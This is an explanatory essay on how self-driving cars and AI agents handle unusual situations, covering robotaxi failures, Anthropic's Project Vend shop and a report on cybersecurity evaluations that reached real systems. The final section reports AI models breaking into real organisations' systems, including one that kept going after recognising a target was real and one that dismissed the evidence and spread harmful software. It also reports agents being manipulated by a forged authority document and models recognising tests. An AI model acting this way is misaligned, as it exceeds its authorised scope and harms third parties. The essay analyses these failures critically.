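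The car's response to the collision is the clearer case of a machine making a mistake that people wouldn't. The software detected a collision and used the object's last recorded positions to work out where the car had been hit, but at that moment only the woman's raised leg was visible to the relevant sensors. It therefore recorded a collision on the side of the car, which it treated as less serious than one at the front, and tried to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the software didn't detect this because of an error in its map.

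The taxi started moving again about a twentieth of a second after it had stopped, before remote staff had connected. They connected within five seconds and could see and hear that something was badly wrong. A camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and one wheel spun because her body was resisting the car's movement. The software treated the spinning wheel as a fault in the car and eventually stopped the car for that reason.

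Exponent says that an alert human driver would have known some kind of impact had occurred and would have investigated before driving on. Such a driver would have expected a woman who had just disappeared in front of the car to be nearby, perhaps underneath it. Even newly hatched chicks go to where a hidden object should be. The taxi had a category for side collisions and a rule for what to do after one, but nothing that made it check where the woman had gone.

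Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and, according to the federal safety agency NHTSA, said the new version would have kept the taxi stationary. The update corrects one response to one kind of collision, so we can't infer from it how the car would handle a different emergency that nobody had planned for.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went out. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat junctions with dark signals as four-way stops, and they could also request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. The cars crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day.

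Waymo (2026) told its regulator that some traffic signals had gone dark by noon without causing notable problems, but that requests from its cars began to rise far above normal at about 5 p.m. With so many requests arriving at once, some cars waited at junctions for a response and added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

A small shortage of staff is enough to cause long delays. If requests arrive at a rate *λ* and workers can answer them at a rate *μ*, then after a time *t* the number still waiting is

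$$(\lambda-\mu)\,t$$

Asking a person works well when cars get confused at different times, but a power cut confuses them all at once. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the workers can answer 10 requests a minute and 12 requests arrive each minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask waits 11 minutes for an answer.

Reports conflict on how many cars stalled. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says over 1,500 Waymo cars did. But Waymo says only 829 of its cars were in the area at any time between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The authority may have counted stops as cars. Waymo also says some of these stops were due to ordinary traffic, and that the cars drove on by themselves after more than 96% of them. That fits the authority's figure of at least 63 cars that somebody had to retrieve.

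SFCTA reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Waymo wouldn't tell the city how many remote workers it had for each car.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure" and not a failure of the cars' software. But as far as Waymo's account shows, the cars also had no information that signals were out across the city, though each could recognise a dark signal. A human driver who had just passed three dark junctions and a street of unlit shops would understand what had happened and wouldn't need to ask for advice at the fourth junction.

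Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests, and it can now tell its cars that a region has lost power. A manager says in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) that cars in such a region no longer need to contact anyone at dark signals. This should reduce the queues, but it also removes a human check. The change would help less in an earthquake, where a car might find a dark signal, rubble and a crowd in the road at the same junction.

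### Safer on average

These cases don't show that self-driving cars are more dangerous than people. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a peer-reviewed study in *Traffic Injury Prevention* covering 56.7 million miles without a human driver. Compared with human drivers in the same cities, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries, though the 95% confidence interval was wide, from 39% to 99%, because such crashes are rare.

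The researchers work for the company. They also had to estimate the number of minor crashes, because many go unreported. However, an earlier study of 25.3 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re found a similar difference in liability claims, which don't depend on police reports. Neither study provides much evidence about deaths. At the average American rate, there would be only about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles, so a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have about an even chance of having none.

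A car can have fewer crashes overall and still handle unusual situations badly. Suppose that one mile in 1,000 is unusual, and that people and machines crash this often, again with made-up numbers:

| | Crashes per million ordinary miles | Crashes per million unusual miles | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 | 50 | 2.05 |
| Machines | 0.4 | 500 | 0.90 |

In this example, driverless cars have less than half as many crashes overall as human drivers, though they are ten times as dangerous when something unusual happens. They could be much safer on ordinary miles because they don't get drunk, tired or bored. If the real figures were like these, replacing human drivers would save lives even if the cars never acquired common sense. But crash rates leave out some of the harm from a failure like the one in San Francisco, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late.

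### An AI shopkeeper

Cars deal mostly with physical situations, while Anthropic's Project Vend tested judgement about people and money. In the first phase, in spring 2025, the company and its partner Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers, who were mostly Anthropic employees.

Customers talked the AI system into many discounts and some free goods. It also bought tungsten cubes at customers' request and sold them for less than it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it said only that it would remember the request. One employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a discount when they were nearly all of its customers. It agreed that this made no sense and said it would stop, but within days it was offering discounts again.

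The model could explain the problem when someone pointed it out, but that didn't reliably change what it did. Anthropic suggested that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to do what customers wanted. If that is right, the failure came more from the training objective than from a lack of data, as we would expect if the partial version of the reduction claim is true.

The second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, used newer models and added another AI agent as chief executive. The business mostly made money. Anthropic thought one of the most useful changes was making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The chief executive was less useful because it approved most requests to treat customers leniently.

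The agents still weren't suspicious of some odd proposals. One employee suggested a contract to buy onions months later at a price fixed now, and both agents were in favour until somebody mentioned that a 1958 American law bans trading in onion futures. When another employee reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper offered that employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage.

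The *Wall Street Journal* ran a version of the shop in its newsroom, where it lost more than $1,000. Reporters gave the agents a forged document in which the board suspended the chief executive's powers. The agents accepted it and made everything free. Like the clerk's Friday message, the document relied on the authority of people at the top to get around the normal rules, but the agents didn't check whether it was genuine.

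These trials are anecdotes, so they can't show how often such mistakes happen. Many of the customers were trying to fool the machine, and nobody tested a human shopkeeper in the same way. The models are also old now.

### Recognising a test

Language models can nevertheless be good at noticing that a situation is artificial. In March 2024, an Anthropic employee described a test in which he had hidden a sentence about pizza toppings in a large collection of documents on topics such as programming and start-ups. Claude 3 Opus, which had the other documents for comparison, found the sentence and remarked that it didn't fit in with them and might be a joke or a test of its attention.

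In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well AI models can tell tests from real use, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both. The score was the probability of rating a random test as more test-like than a random real case. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people and 0.5 for guessing. In the same year, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had said it might be in a test in about 13% of the conversations from one automated safety check.

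So models can pick up some sense of what is artificial during training, though they may rely on superficial signs such as tidy formatting. They also need to recognise when a situation is real. If nearly every dramatic situation a model meets is a test, it can do very well by assuming that they all are, but it will then mistake a real one for a test.

### When the test was real

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes exercises in which a model had to break into fictional computer systems and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt said that everything was a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the exercises with it. Three of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

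Each model saw signs that it was dealing with the real world, but they responded differently.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target. Its written reasoning shows that it eventually recognised the company's system as real in all four, but it didn't stop in any of them. In two, it argued that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 planned to put harmful software on a public website. It noted early on that this would be a real attack if the internet were real, and "NOT okay". It needed an email account to publish the software, and it spent a long time trying to get a phone number and the money to pay for one. Anthropic says this difficulty would probably have made a person realise that it was no longer an exercise. The model instead decided that it was in a simulation, for two reasons. It didn't recognise the organisations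 that vouched for the security of its connections, although they were genuine, and it took the year shown on the computers, 2026, as proof that the scene was staged.

The second reason is an example of an outdated baseline. The model had presumably learned from text written mostly before 2026, so the correct date looked wrong to it. It never reconsidered its conclusion, and when real computers began to install the software, it took them for scripted actors in the exercise. The software ran on 15 real systems.

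The third model, an internal research model, scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. It then found that the computer belonged to an account unrelated to the exercise, inferred that the target was real, and stopped without being told to.

Compared with the clerk, Opus 4.7 noticed the anomaly but didn't stop, and Mythos 5 noticed it but explained it away. Only the third model both noticed and stopped, but it had done some damage by then. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, but warns that three incidents aren't a controlled comparison.

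Anthropic also considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. This is partly fair, because the prompt was false and such exercises often include realistic details. However, the account comes from the company that made the models, and an outside review by the evaluation organisation METR was still under discussion when Anthropic published it. Anthropic found the three incidents by searching 141,006 runs for cases where a model had reached the internet and broken into something. That search would have missed a model that recognised the real internet and stopped before doing harm, so we can't tell how often this happened.

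The false prompt is a better excuse for believing in the simulation than for acting on that belief. Suppose a model starts with odds of 1,000 to 1 that everything is simulated, then sees three independent signs, each five times as likely in the real world as in a simulation. The odds fall to 8 to 1. The model would still be right to think that it is probably in a simulation, but there would now be an 11% chance that it is attacking a real company. As with the clerk's phone call, that is enough reason to stop and ask, since pausing does little harm if it is only an exercise. Anthropic takes a similar view of Mythos 5, saying that the model's efforts to publish the software fell short of ideal behaviour whatever it believed. It adds that the model probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet at all if the prompt had stated clearly which systems were part of the exercise.
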